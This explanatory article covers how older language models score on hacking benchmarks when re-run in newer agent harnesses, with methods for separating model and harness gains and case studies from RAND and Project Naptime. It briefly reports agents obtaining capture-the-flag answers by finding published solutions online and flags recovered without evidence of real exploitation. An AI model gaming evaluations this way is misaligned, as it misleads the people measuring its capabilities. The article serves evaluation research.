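# Re-testing older language models with newer agent harnesses on security tasks

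## Models, harnesses and security tests

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. By itself it can do nothing else, so it cannot open a file, run a command or keep a record of its earlier attempts. To test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, researchers connect it to a computer through a second piece of software, called a harness or scaffold. The harness sends the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and controls when the process stops. The model and the harness together make an agent. The underlying model is the model as its developer supplies it, including any fine-tuning, without a harness.

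A score on a hacking test measures an agent, meaning a model together with its harness. Harnesses changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, but many models from the start of that period remained available. In a retrospective test, researchers rerun one of those models with a later harness or a larger budget, on tasks once used to test it or other models of its time.

### One attempt, step by step

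Most of the tests borrow their format from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), which human hackers have held since 1993. The organisers usually hide a short string, the flag, in a file or on a deliberately vulnerable server, and a team scores by submitting it. A computer can check the answer, so nobody has to judge how good the hacking was. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an easy example, a text file of seemingly random numbers with a note saying that the sender insists it is a QR code.

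An agent might attempt this task as follows. The harness starts a container, which is a sealed-off Linux system, and copies the file into it. It then sends the model a prompt with the task description, the file name and the flag format. The model replies with a line of reasoning and a command that prints the file. The harness extracts the command, runs it, and adds the output to a running record, which it sends to the model on the next turn. The model then writes a script that draws the numbers as black and white squares, but the script crashes because the rows differ in length. The harness adds the error message to the record, and the model's next version of the script pads the short rows. The picture now scans and yields a string in the right format. The model submits the string, and the harness compares it with the stored answer and ends the attempt.

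*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divides this loop into three operations. At step *t*, the agent turns its memory *m*(*t*) into a response containing an action (act). The harness carries out the action, which changes the environment and returns an observation (execute). The response and observation then go into the memory for the next step, *m*(*t*+1) (update). Only the first operation calls the model. The harness's programmer chose what the memory contains, how long a command may run and how much of its output comes back.

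### The parts of a harness

The earliest harnesses offered few tools. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) gave the model a command line and a way to submit an answer. A year later, Shao and colleagues added functions that translate a compiled program back into readable code, check a candidate flag, or give up. Zhang and colleagues tested a persistent terminal and web search. By 2026, researchers could use ready-made tools, and *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) ran three general coding assistants, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, unmodified. These are plain agents, meaning models that run in a simple general-purpose loop with a command line and no security-specific machinery. PentestGPT V2, by contrast, is a specialised harness that, according to Dhakal and colleagues, combines 38 tools with a memory system and a search over possible lines of attack.

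The working environment also matters, because if a program is missing from the container, the model spends turns installing it or goes without. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) installed the programs that their logs showed the model had tried to use, and moved the agent to Kali Linux, a version of Linux built for security work. They also had the model return its commands in a fixed machine-readable format, which reduced malformed commands.

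In a planning step, the model writes its reasoning or a plan before it writes a command. In the ReAct pattern, the model writes a short thought before every action. In Plan & Solve, it uses one turn to draft a plan and then follows it. Turtayev and colleagues combined the two in an agent that had 30 turns, with a plan inserted before the twelfth. GPT-4o wrote the thoughts and commands, but o1-preview, a newer model, wrote the plan. When a harness uses a second model in this way, it is imprecise to call the result "the model's score".

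Early harnesses look most limited in their memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, called its context window, and early harnesses stayed within it by discarding old turns. The Cybench agent kept the initial prompt and the last three steps. Turtayev and colleagues started with a baseline that kept five steps and cut each output to 500 characters. They later kept the whole history and cut each output to 3,500 characters. An agent that remembers only a few steps can repeat an approach that already failed. For long attempts, later harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary when the record nears the limit, so the attempt can continue.

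Two more parts are settings: the number of attempts and the token budget, which is the most text an agent may process in one attempt (a token is a word or part of one). For most models, Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 steps, with limits of 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Even if those limits applied afresh at each step, an attempt could use at most 120,000 tokens. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which surveys two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a harness experiment with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Dhakal and colleagues capped spending instead, with limits from $0.75 per task for GPT-5 to $5 for GPT-5.5.

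### The test sets

InterCode-CTF is the easiest of the task sets used repeatedly in this literature. Yang and colleagues took its 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and Zhang and colleagues report that the tasks took their authors an average of 3.5 minutes to solve. An agent solves a task by submitting the correct flag. Later studies use fewer tasks because some no longer work, for example because they depend on web pages that no longer exist. Turtayev and colleagues used 85.

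NYU CTF Bench contains 200 university-level tasks from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, New York University's annual contest. The tasks fall into six categories (cryptography, forensics, binary exploitation, reverse engineering, web and miscellaneous). The contest's organisers rated their difficulty from 1 to 500 points. Shao and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of five attempts produced the flag.

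Cybench is smaller, but its hardest tasks are much harder. It has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It measures difficulty by the time the first human team took to solve each task, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Scoring is again all or nothing, although Zhang and colleagues also split each task into subtasks that can earn partial credit.

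The XBOW set consists of 104 web applications with deliberate flaws, each containing a hidden flag. The security company XBOW (2024) commissioned them from outside suppliers so that they could not already be in any model's training data, and then published them. XBOW sorts them into easy, medium and hard, and Dhakal and colleagues count 26 categories of flaw. Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the tasks before the full set would run, so two studies that both report results on "the XBOW benchmark" may not have used identical copies.

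*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces puzzles with 1,507 real, already-patched vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the main version, the agent receives the unpatched code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The input counts only if it crashes the program before the patch and not after. Three other versions give the agent less or more information, from no description to the patch itself.

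The last is Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024). *LLMSecCode* (2024) lists seven tests in the suite, including tests of whether a model complies with requests for help in an attack, whether the code it generates is secure, and whether it can exploit vulnerable programs. The exploitation test is the relevant one for retrospective testing. *LLMSecCode* also reports that a second language model judges the answers in several of the tests. According to Turtayev and colleagues, models solved less than half of the tasks in each of CyberSecEval 2, InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench at release.

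### How the scores work

Models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. There are therefore two ways to count successes. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of *k* attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 20% chance per attempt becomes 67% over five attempts and 89% over ten.

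Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@5 scores. Suppose one agent always solves half of a test set and never solves the other half, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@5 of 50% and the second has a pass@5 of about 97%. Readers can therefore learn very little from comparing one study's pass@5 with another's pass@1.

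A time horizon measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Evaluators record how long each task takes a skilled person, measure how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it drops to a stated level, usually 50%. At that level, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a specialist an hour, however long the agent takes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the method, and the UK AI Security Institute applies it to its own cyber tasks. The Institute uses experts' estimates of how long a task takes people, whereas Cybench uses the fastest team's time in a live competition, so a task rated at one hour by one may not be rated at one hour by the other.

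### Why an old score goes stale

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, harness and budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with better elicitation. Nobody can observe the whole gap, because nobody has the best possible harness. If a retrospective test produces a higher score, the gap was at least as large as the increase.

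A model's score can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed, because some of the failures behind an early score came from the harness. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that under a ten-turn limit their agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. In *NYU CTF Bench*, running out of rounds, exceeding the token limit and failing to connect to the challenge together made up about 37% of GPT-4's failures, 47% of Claude 3's and 53% of GPT-3.5's. Many of those attempts would no doubt have failed even with more rounds and tokens, but the counts don't show how many.

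The UK AI Security Institute warns that it may be underestimating the upper limit of what models can do, because it often has no access to fine-tuning, does not use as much computation per attempt as it could, and does not always build a harness to suit the model.

Differences between harnesses most obviously distort trend lines. If a 2023 model was tested with a 2023 harness and a 2025 model with a 2025 harness, the slope combines progress in models with progress in harnesses. Re-testing the old model with the new harness can raise the early end of the line and make it less steep. The newest models' scores stay the same, because they were already tested with the better harness.

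Developers test models before releasing them, and Wang and colleagues note that the system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) for several model families, including Claude, Kimi and GLM, include CyberGym results. A release decision based on such a result assumes that the model's capability will stay roughly where the test found it. If that assumption is wrong, a company that offers the model through its own interface can add monitoring. But a developer that has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them, and anyone who downloaded them can use the model with any later harness.

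Forecasts carry over any errors in the trend line, and extending the line to 2028 also assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. Harnesses may not improve at the same pace as models. Their improvement might stop sooner, or it might come well after a model's release, in which case the model's score at launch is a poor guide to what people will do with it a year later.

Dhakal and colleagues point out that papers on hacking agents often change the model and the harness at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of the two produced the higher score. The retrospective studies try to find out by keeping the older model fixed, giving it the newer harness, and measuring how much of the gap between it and newer models disappears, which an ordinary leaderboard does not show.

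## How a fair re-test is designed

An old model's score in a new harness means little by itself. Researchers have to compare it with the old model's score in the old harness. If they also want to know how much of the field's progress came from harnesses, they need the new model's score in both. The four scores fit in a grid. This one is an invented example:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
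| Old model | 30% | 60% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

A leaderboard would normally show only the 30% and the 70%, a gap of 40 points. Suppose the harness changes first. The old model goes from 30% to 60%, so the harness earns 30 points, and replacing the old model with the new one adds the last 10. Now suppose the model changes first. The score goes from 30% to 50%, and the new harness earns only 20 points by taking it to 70%. Both routes start and end at the same scores, and nothing in the data makes one of them correct. One compromise is to average over the two orders, which gives the harness 25 points and the model 15. (With two factors, this average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a gain that several contributors earned together.)

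The order matters because the new harness adds 30 points to the old model's score but only 20 to the new model's. The difference, 20 − 30 = −10, is the interaction. A negative interaction means that the two improvements overlap. Perhaps the new model already avoids repeating failed approaches, so a harness with a better memory has less to add. A positive interaction would mean that the new harness depends on skills that the old model lacks. If the interaction is zero, both orders give the same answer.

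Retrospective tests can easily omit the new model in the old harness, since few people have a reason to run a current model in outdated software. In the example, a researcher without that score would credit the harness with 30 of the 40 points and might report that harnesses produced three-quarters of the progress. Including the new model's 50% score in the old harness lowers the harness's average share to 62.5% and the bottom of the range to half. Without that score, a researcher can still say how much the old model gained from the new harness, but not what share of all progress that gain represents.

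Everything else has to stay the same across the four runs. Dhakal and colleagues list the prompt, tools, budget and choice of tasks among the things that vary along with the model in published comparisons. If the new harness also gets ten times the budget, the budget's effect will appear in the grid as part of the harness's effect.

Even a long series of measurements cannot separate the effects of model and harness if both always change together. Irregular, a company that runs private security tests, plots success on its hardest tasks in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Success stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular notes that the points come from different model generations and harness set-ups, and it credits the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data and harnesses.

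With more than two models or harnesses, researchers often divide up the variance of the scores instead. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, splits it among the model, the harness, their interaction, and variation between repeated runs. A harness's effect is its mean score across all models minus the overall mean, and a model's effect is calculated the same way. In the invented grid, the harness means are 40% and 65% and the model means are 45% and 60%. The differences, 25 and 15 points, match the averages over the two orders and give the harness 62.5% of the 40-point total. Variance uses squared differences, which gives the larger effect more weight, so the harness accounts for 71% of the variance, the model for 26% and the interaction for 3%. *MedicalHarness* also defines a "harness share" that includes the interaction, which is 74% here. Because the same four scores can give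 a harness share of 62.5%, 71% or 74%, readers need to know which measure a study uses.

### Percentage points and log-odds

A model that solves 90% of a test set can gain at most 10 percentage points from a new harness. Statisticians often deal with this limit by converting success rates to log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for a success rate *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by the same factor.

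Suppose a harness multiplies the odds of success by four for every model. A model at 50% has odds of 1, which become 4, or 80%. A model at 90% has odds of 9, which become 36, or about 97%. In percentage points, the first model gained 30 and the second about 7, so the interaction is about −23 points. In log-odds, both gained ln 4, so there is no interaction.

When one model starts near zero, which model gained more can depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or odds. If an old model goes from 2% to 10% and a new one goes from 50% to 65%, the new model gains more points (15 against 8), but the old model's odds rise more than fivefold while the new model's odds don't quite double.

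Percentage points measure how many more of these particular tasks an agent solves, which is often what an evaluator wants to know. Log-odds are better for testing whether two models responded differently to a harness after allowing for how much each could still improve. It is reassuring when the two scales agree. In the invented grid, the harness gains are 1.25 and 0.85 in log-odds, so the interaction is negative on both scales. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so a model that goes from solving no tasks to solving one has an infinite gain. This makes them awkward to use for early security tests, in which many models solved nothing at the harder levels.

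Log-odds correct only for a ceiling at 100%, but a test set can have a lower ceiling. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in simulated workspaces, ran a harness with neither, either or both of two additions, labelled "skills" and "meta". With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the additions raised success by 47 and 54 points, but the interaction was −51. For the stronger models, either addition alone raised success from near zero to about 55–60%, and adding the other raised it little further. The paper takes this as consistent with a limit set by task difficulty, meaning that the remaining tasks were too hard with either addition. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the gains were 22 and 26 points and the interaction was −9, too small to distinguish from zero.

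### Harness gains differ between models

Much of the best evidence on how models and harnesses interact comes from outside security. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the design and predictions before collecting the data. One harness was a ReAct loop. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a full plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. Each model attempted 139 questions three times in each harness.

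Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest gap, scoring 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater on the harder of two levels. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harness. Within Anthropic's models this held on the easier level, where the gap between best and worst harness fell from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder level the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the most capable of the three was also the most sensitive to the harness. A regression on the log-odds scale rejected both the hypothesis that harnesses affect all models equally and the direction Starace predicted, since most of the other models gained less from the structured harnesses than Opus did. Capability doesn't seem to explain the pattern in either direction, because GPT-5.5, another leading model, moved by only 6 points on the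 harder level.

The 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The fault mostly affected the two structured harnesses, so counting the failures lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to their design. Excluding the failures could inflate those scores if they fell on difficult questions. The ReAct loop also had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the loop and its tools. A 14-point gap would still be large enough to reverse many published rankings, but the 28-point figure is the largest of several estimates, so it is a poor guide to the typical harness effect.

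Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found a bigger difference on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the 39 tasks in a harness called CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, which suggests that CORE-Agent is not simply a poor harness. It solved every task there and 92.3% in Claude Code, the coding assistant from the model's own developer.

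The logs give a partial explanation. GPT-5.4 tried to read its answer from an image of a figure 56% of the time in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Across the study, such readings were correct 93% of the time after the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the model resorted to them because the code had failed.

A model can get the same score in two harnesses while solving different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on the 39 tasks in both CORE-Agent and a third harness, OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of them. Two runs in the same harness would also differ on some tasks, so the harnesses don't explain all 12 differences. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that model and harness effects are "not cleanly separable", because the harness limits which routes to a solution are available and the model determines how well those routes are used. Researchers can still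 test each model in each harness and calculate an interaction, but they can't assume the result would hold for a different pair of models.

Neither study tested security tasks, where the evidence is thinner. In the Cybench paper, some models got a persistent terminal and web search in place of a basic command line. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, with these tools Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to between 10% and 15%. Claude solved one more of the 40 tasks and GPT-4o solved one to three fewer, differences that could easily be chance.

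The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested safe behaviour rather than hacking, found that the interaction between harness and test set explained about three times as much variance as the harness's average effect. That average effect was small, but the harness moved one model's score on one test set by as much as 47.5 points. A harness gain measured on Cybench may therefore not carry over to CyberGym.

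In extreme cases, the harness does the model's work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The test's standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result automatically. On one of the tasks, seven models, from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Fable 5, submitted identical and fully correct files. When the models had to do those steps themselves, their scores ranged from zero to perfect. A retrospective test with the automatic harness would therefore make Llama seem to have caught up with models released much later. Testing a script with no language model exposes the problem. On the original leaderboard, such a script scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for the leading models. Researchers could run the same check on a specialised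 hacking harness.

### Leaked answers

Even a complete grid gives a wrong answer if something distorts one cell more than the others. Capture-the-flag tasks are especially exposed to leaks, because people who solve them in competitions often publish their solutions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its test logs for such cases. On Cybench, it found that GPT-5 had solved a task by finding a solution online three times, and o3 once. It found no cases for the other models in the comparison, including the older ones. The numbers of attempts varied, so these counts aren't rates, but the pattern makes sense because a more capable agent is better at searching. If the new harness adds web access, leaks will tend to raise the new model's score in that harness most. This exaggerates the progress of models and adds a spurious positive interaction between model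 and harness.

Solutions can also leak into a model's training data. A model trained after the write-ups appeared may remember them in either harness, so recall can look like model progress in the grid. A better harness also has less to add on tasks the model remembers. Older models can be affected too, and Irregular notes that some of their Cybench results in its chart had to be lowered because of contamination. CAISI describes a case where agents could get a flag without memory or the internet, because someone had accidentally left it in a configuration file they could reach.

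Evaluators can cut off internet access, or allow it only for installing software, and keep their tasks private, as Irregular does. They can also rewrite public tasks. *Capture the Flags* (2026) proposes testing agents on families of variants that preserve a task's meaning, which should make remembering the original less useful. CAISI recommends reading transcripts with the help of AI tools, closing loopholes in tasks and stating the rules clearly in the prompt.

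*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) analysed transcripts of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 tasks and found evidence of real exploitation behind only 62–87% of the recovered flags. The other flags weren't necessarily obtained by cheating, since a log may be too sparse to show how the model got the flag. For each combination of model and harness, a re-test could report both the total number of flags recovered and the number backed by evidence of exploitation. A gain from the newer harness would be more credible if it appeared in both counts.

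### Models that change and harnesses that do not fit

A retrospective test assumes that the model hasn't changed since it was first tested. Developers retire some models and sometimes change others without renaming them. If the updated version performs better than the original, comparing its new score with the old published one makes the harness look more effective than it is. A weaker version makes the harness look less effective. Starace used dated versions where the developers offered them but couldn't do so for a preview version of Gemini. Downloaded weights avoid the problem. For other models, the best control is to rerun the model in the old harness at the same time as the new one, instead of relying on the published score.

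Retirement also limits which models researchers can test. Those still available may be the ones customers kept using, which aren't necessarily typical of their time. Careful testing can't correct for this, so the results apply only to the models still available.

Harness versions also change. In their repeated runs, Nadgir and colleagues used Codex version 0.122 for GPT-5.1 and version 0.130 for the other four models. The different versions may not have affected the results, but researchers who attribute gains to harnesses should record the harness version as carefully as they record the model.

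An older model may also fail in a new harness because the two are incompatible. During training, newer models learn particular formats for calling tools, and harness developers build around those formats. An older model may produce the right command in a format that the harness rejects. It may also have a smaller context window than the harness was designed for. Starace had to cut the oldest tool records from some of the longer attempts, mostly for the smaller Claude models. These problems make the older model look weaker than it is and understate the gain from the harness.

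A fair re-test uses a small adapter to translate the old model's output into the format the newer harness expects, and counts the calls that still fail. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by several government AI safety institutes, varied prompts and tools on Cybench and InterCode. It also examined transcripts for malformed tool calls and for agents that declared a task impossible and gave up. A low score with many malformed calls reflects the fit between model and harness more than skill at hacking. An adapter that repairs the content of a command as well as its format goes too far, because it is doing part of the task.

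### Tuning and refusals

Developers improve harnesses by looking at where agents fail. Nadgir and colleagues list what developers adjust in this way, including prompts, time limits and the handling of missing software. If developers look at failures on the test tasks, some of the improvement will be specific to those tasks. This inflates scores in the new harness, most of all for whichever model the developers used while tuning.

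Choosing the best of many variants raises the score even if none of them is a real improvement. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, and a developer tries ten equally good prompts and reports the best result, the expected score is about 62%. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that evaluators need to find the upper limit of what a model can do, and searching for that limit makes this bias hard to avoid. Scoring the harness on a separate set of tasks that nobody consults until the harness is final removes the bias. Nadgir and colleagues built a set of 19 tasks in mostly different scientific fields for a similar purpose, and the best agents still scored near the top on it.

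Unequal tuning effort also skews the comparison. Starace points out that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did lighter work for the others. Extra tuning for the new model makes its progress look larger, while extra tuning for the old model, because it is the subject of the re-test, makes the harness gain look larger. The simplest rule is to give each model the same number of trials during development and to publish that number.

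Refusals can look like a lack of skill. Many models decline some requests for help with hacking, and whether they do can depend on the harness. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports refusals in some harnesses but none in its own, ARTEMIS, with the same underlying models, and attributes the difference to the harness and its prompts. If the old harness triggers refusals and the new one doesn't, the harness gain partly reflects the model's greater willingness to help. That part may legitimately count in an estimate of possible misuse, but not in a test of whether better tools or memory helped. Stricter safeguards in a new model make model progress look smaller. Researchers can count refusals separately for each combination of model and harness, and report scores with and without them.

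### Changed tasks and second chances

Researchers repair mistakes in old test sets. In CORE-Bench's hardest version, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong answers in the scoring key, and 20 tasks that an agent could solve by a shortcut. Repairing an unsolvable task raises later scores and closing a shortcut lowers them, so comparing an old score on the original tasks with a new score on the repaired ones can be biased in either direction.

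The way researchers find errors can introduce another bias. Many of the errors surfaced only when agents became good enough to run into them, and Nadgir and colleagues looked for them in the logs of their best agents. If researchers check a strong agent's failures for grading mistakes but not a weak agent's, only the strong agent gains from the corrections. To prevent this, all four cells should use the same repaired copy of the tasks and the same scoring rules, which takes less work than most of the other controls.

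Re-running only the tasks that the old agent failed costs less, but it always favours the new set-up, because the old successes stay in the total while the failures get another chance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. It solves half of them in the first run, and re-running the other half, with no improvement to the agent, brings the total to 75%.

A security study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a larger token budget from that of a second attempt. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the findings, says that re-running the model's failures with ten million tokens raised the horizon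 from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of that increase may come from the second attempt. Re-running the same failures at the original budget would show how much.

Starace's re-runs avoid this problem because they covered only attempts that had crashed or never started, not wrong answers. When a full re-run is too expensive, researchers can also re-run a random sample of the earlier successes to estimate how many would fail under the new set-up.

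### Small samples

Suppose an agent solves 20 of Cybench's 40 tasks. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 35.2% to 64.8%. The simpler textbook formula, 50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), gives 34.5% to 65.5%. Nadgir and colleagues report nearly the same interval, 36.2% to 66.1%, for the score of 51.3% on their 39 tasks.

Comparisons are less certain than single scores. If each score in the invented grid came from a separate sample of 40 tasks, the average harness gain would be 25 points, give or take 15. The interaction would be −10, give or take 30, so the data would be compatible with a large overlap, with none, or with a harness that helps the new model more. An interval around −10 would just exclude zero with about 350 tasks per cell. Most test sets in this literature are smaller, which is a good reason to distrust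 any claim about interactions that rests on Cybench alone.

Using the same tasks for every combination of model and harness makes the comparison more precise, because the same tasks tend to be hard in each combination and part of the variation cancels out. If the old model is tested on 40 tasks, and in the new harness it solves 13 that it used to fail and fails one that it used to solve, its score rises by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. Using a separate sample of tasks for each harness would give a margin of about 21 points.

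Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on each score. On its easier capture-the-flag tasks, UK AISI averages ten runs for older models and five for newer ones, with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. However, five runs on 40 tasks are not equivalent to one run on 200, because the 40 tasks may be unrepresentative. Starace accounted for this when calculating confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping the three attempts at each question together.

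Differences between harnesses can look large when the comparison uses few tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues changed only the harness on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and moved one model's score by up to 0.267, enough to reorder the models. With 15 tasks per combination of model and harness, that is a difference of four tasks, which they say is about as large as the noise in a single run.

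### The RAND re-test

A comparison can be useful even if it can't separate any of these causes. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three series of hacking challenges, half of them with access to AI models including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest series, the completion rate with AI access was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with technical backgrounds, but the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the two harder series, with or without AI. The models refused requests from half of the participants who had access to them.

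RAND researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

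At least three things changed between the studies. The models were newer. The harness was Claude Code, which runs commands itself, whereas the participants had used the models as chatbots. The operators were researchers supervising an agent instead of recruits trying to solve the challenges with advice from a model. With three factors, the four-cell grid grows to eight cells, and RAND filled in only two, which differ in all three factors. The share of the difference attributed to the harness could take up to four values, depending on whether the model, the operator, both or neither had already been changed.

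Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. They present this as a finding about real attacks, since an attacker might do the same on a system that someone else has already broken into. In a comparison of models, this carry-over biases the results towards whichever model goes later. Resetting the target before each run would prevent that.

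RAND's practical point still holds. Someone deciding how quickly to patch a system needs to know what an attacker can do with the products now on sale, and the reason for the improvement hardly matters. The claim that novices can do this has slightly less direct support, because no novices took part in the re-test, but the simple prompts make the claim plausible.

To find out what caused the change, RAND could start by running Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, supervised by the same researchers. If Opus 4.1 also solved the harder challenges, much of the capability already existed at the time of the trial, and chatbot access was a poor way to elicit it. If it failed where Opus 4.6 succeeded, more of the improvement would be due to the newer model. A further trial, with novices using Claude Code and the newer models, would show how much the results still depend on the operator.

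## Earlier models in later harnesses on the same tasks

RAND didn't run an older model in the newer harness, but other researchers have done this with models from 2023 and 2024. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores aren't a guide to current capability. The comparisons still show how much of a low early score came from the harness.

### Project Naptime

In April 2024, Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* gave language models the source code of small, flawed programs and asked for an input that would exploit each flaw. In the buffer overflow test, the input had to run past the end of a fixed block of memory and change a number stored beyond it. A model earned half a point for changing the number and a full point for changing it to a value in the required range. Another test covered more kinds of memory errors and gave no partial credit. Most models scored zero on buffer overflows,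 and Meta concluded that then-current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown software flaws, argued that Meta had made the tasks unrealistically difficult. The model received a whole source file, couldn't run the program, and had to reply with a single answer in a fixed format, without any reasoning. Meta tested GPT-4 Turbo because the standard GPT-4 didn't support that format.

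Glazunov and Brand re-ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in a harness called Naptime. It let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a reporting tool that sent finished answers to an automatic check. Each attempt could last 16 steps. They also repeated Meta's original prompt, with the same numbers of attempts, so readers can separate the effect of the harness from the effect of trying again. GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflow scores were:

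| | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The widely quoted rise from 0.05 to 1.00 compares Meta's published score with Naptime's score over ten or 20 attempts. On a single attempt, the harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.71. Averaged over the two orders of adding the harness and the extra attempts, as in the earlier grid, the harness accounts for about three-quarters of the full rise and the extra attempts for the rest. The original prompt's score of 0.20 over repeated attempts overstates how well it worked, because every success was a half-point answer, which a model could get by producing an input of roughly the right length. Glazunov and Brand therefore expected the score to level off near 0.50 however many attempts they allowed.

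GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing. Over 20 attempts, it scored 0.19 with the original prompt and 0.21 in Naptime. With one attempt, the two models scored 0.01 and 0.02 with the original prompt, and 0.04 and 0.71 in Naptime. This is a large positive interaction between model and harness. Glazunov and Brand explain it by how many things a model has to get right in the richer environment. Within one attempt, it must request the code, write a working script, run the program and report the result.

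Part of the explanation may be that the prompt, which the researchers had kept close to Meta's, never told the model to look for a vulnerability. When they added a sentence with that instruction, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve as well but did not report testing it this way. They also re-tested only the models from Meta's evaluation that were known to use tools well, so GPT-4 Turbo's gain is probably larger than a typical model of the time would have shown.

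The other headline figure, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on "advanced memory corruption", needs more correction. The 0.24 was the previous best score by any model, and GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16. Glazunov and Brand then made crashes easier to reproduce by recompiling the test programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. With the original prompt and a single attempt, GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled to 0.32. The model had no new tools yet, so about a fifth of its original failures (16 of 84 points) may have been caused by the test. Naptime raised the single-attempt score only to 0.36. Over 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.42 with the original prompt and 0.76 with Naptime.

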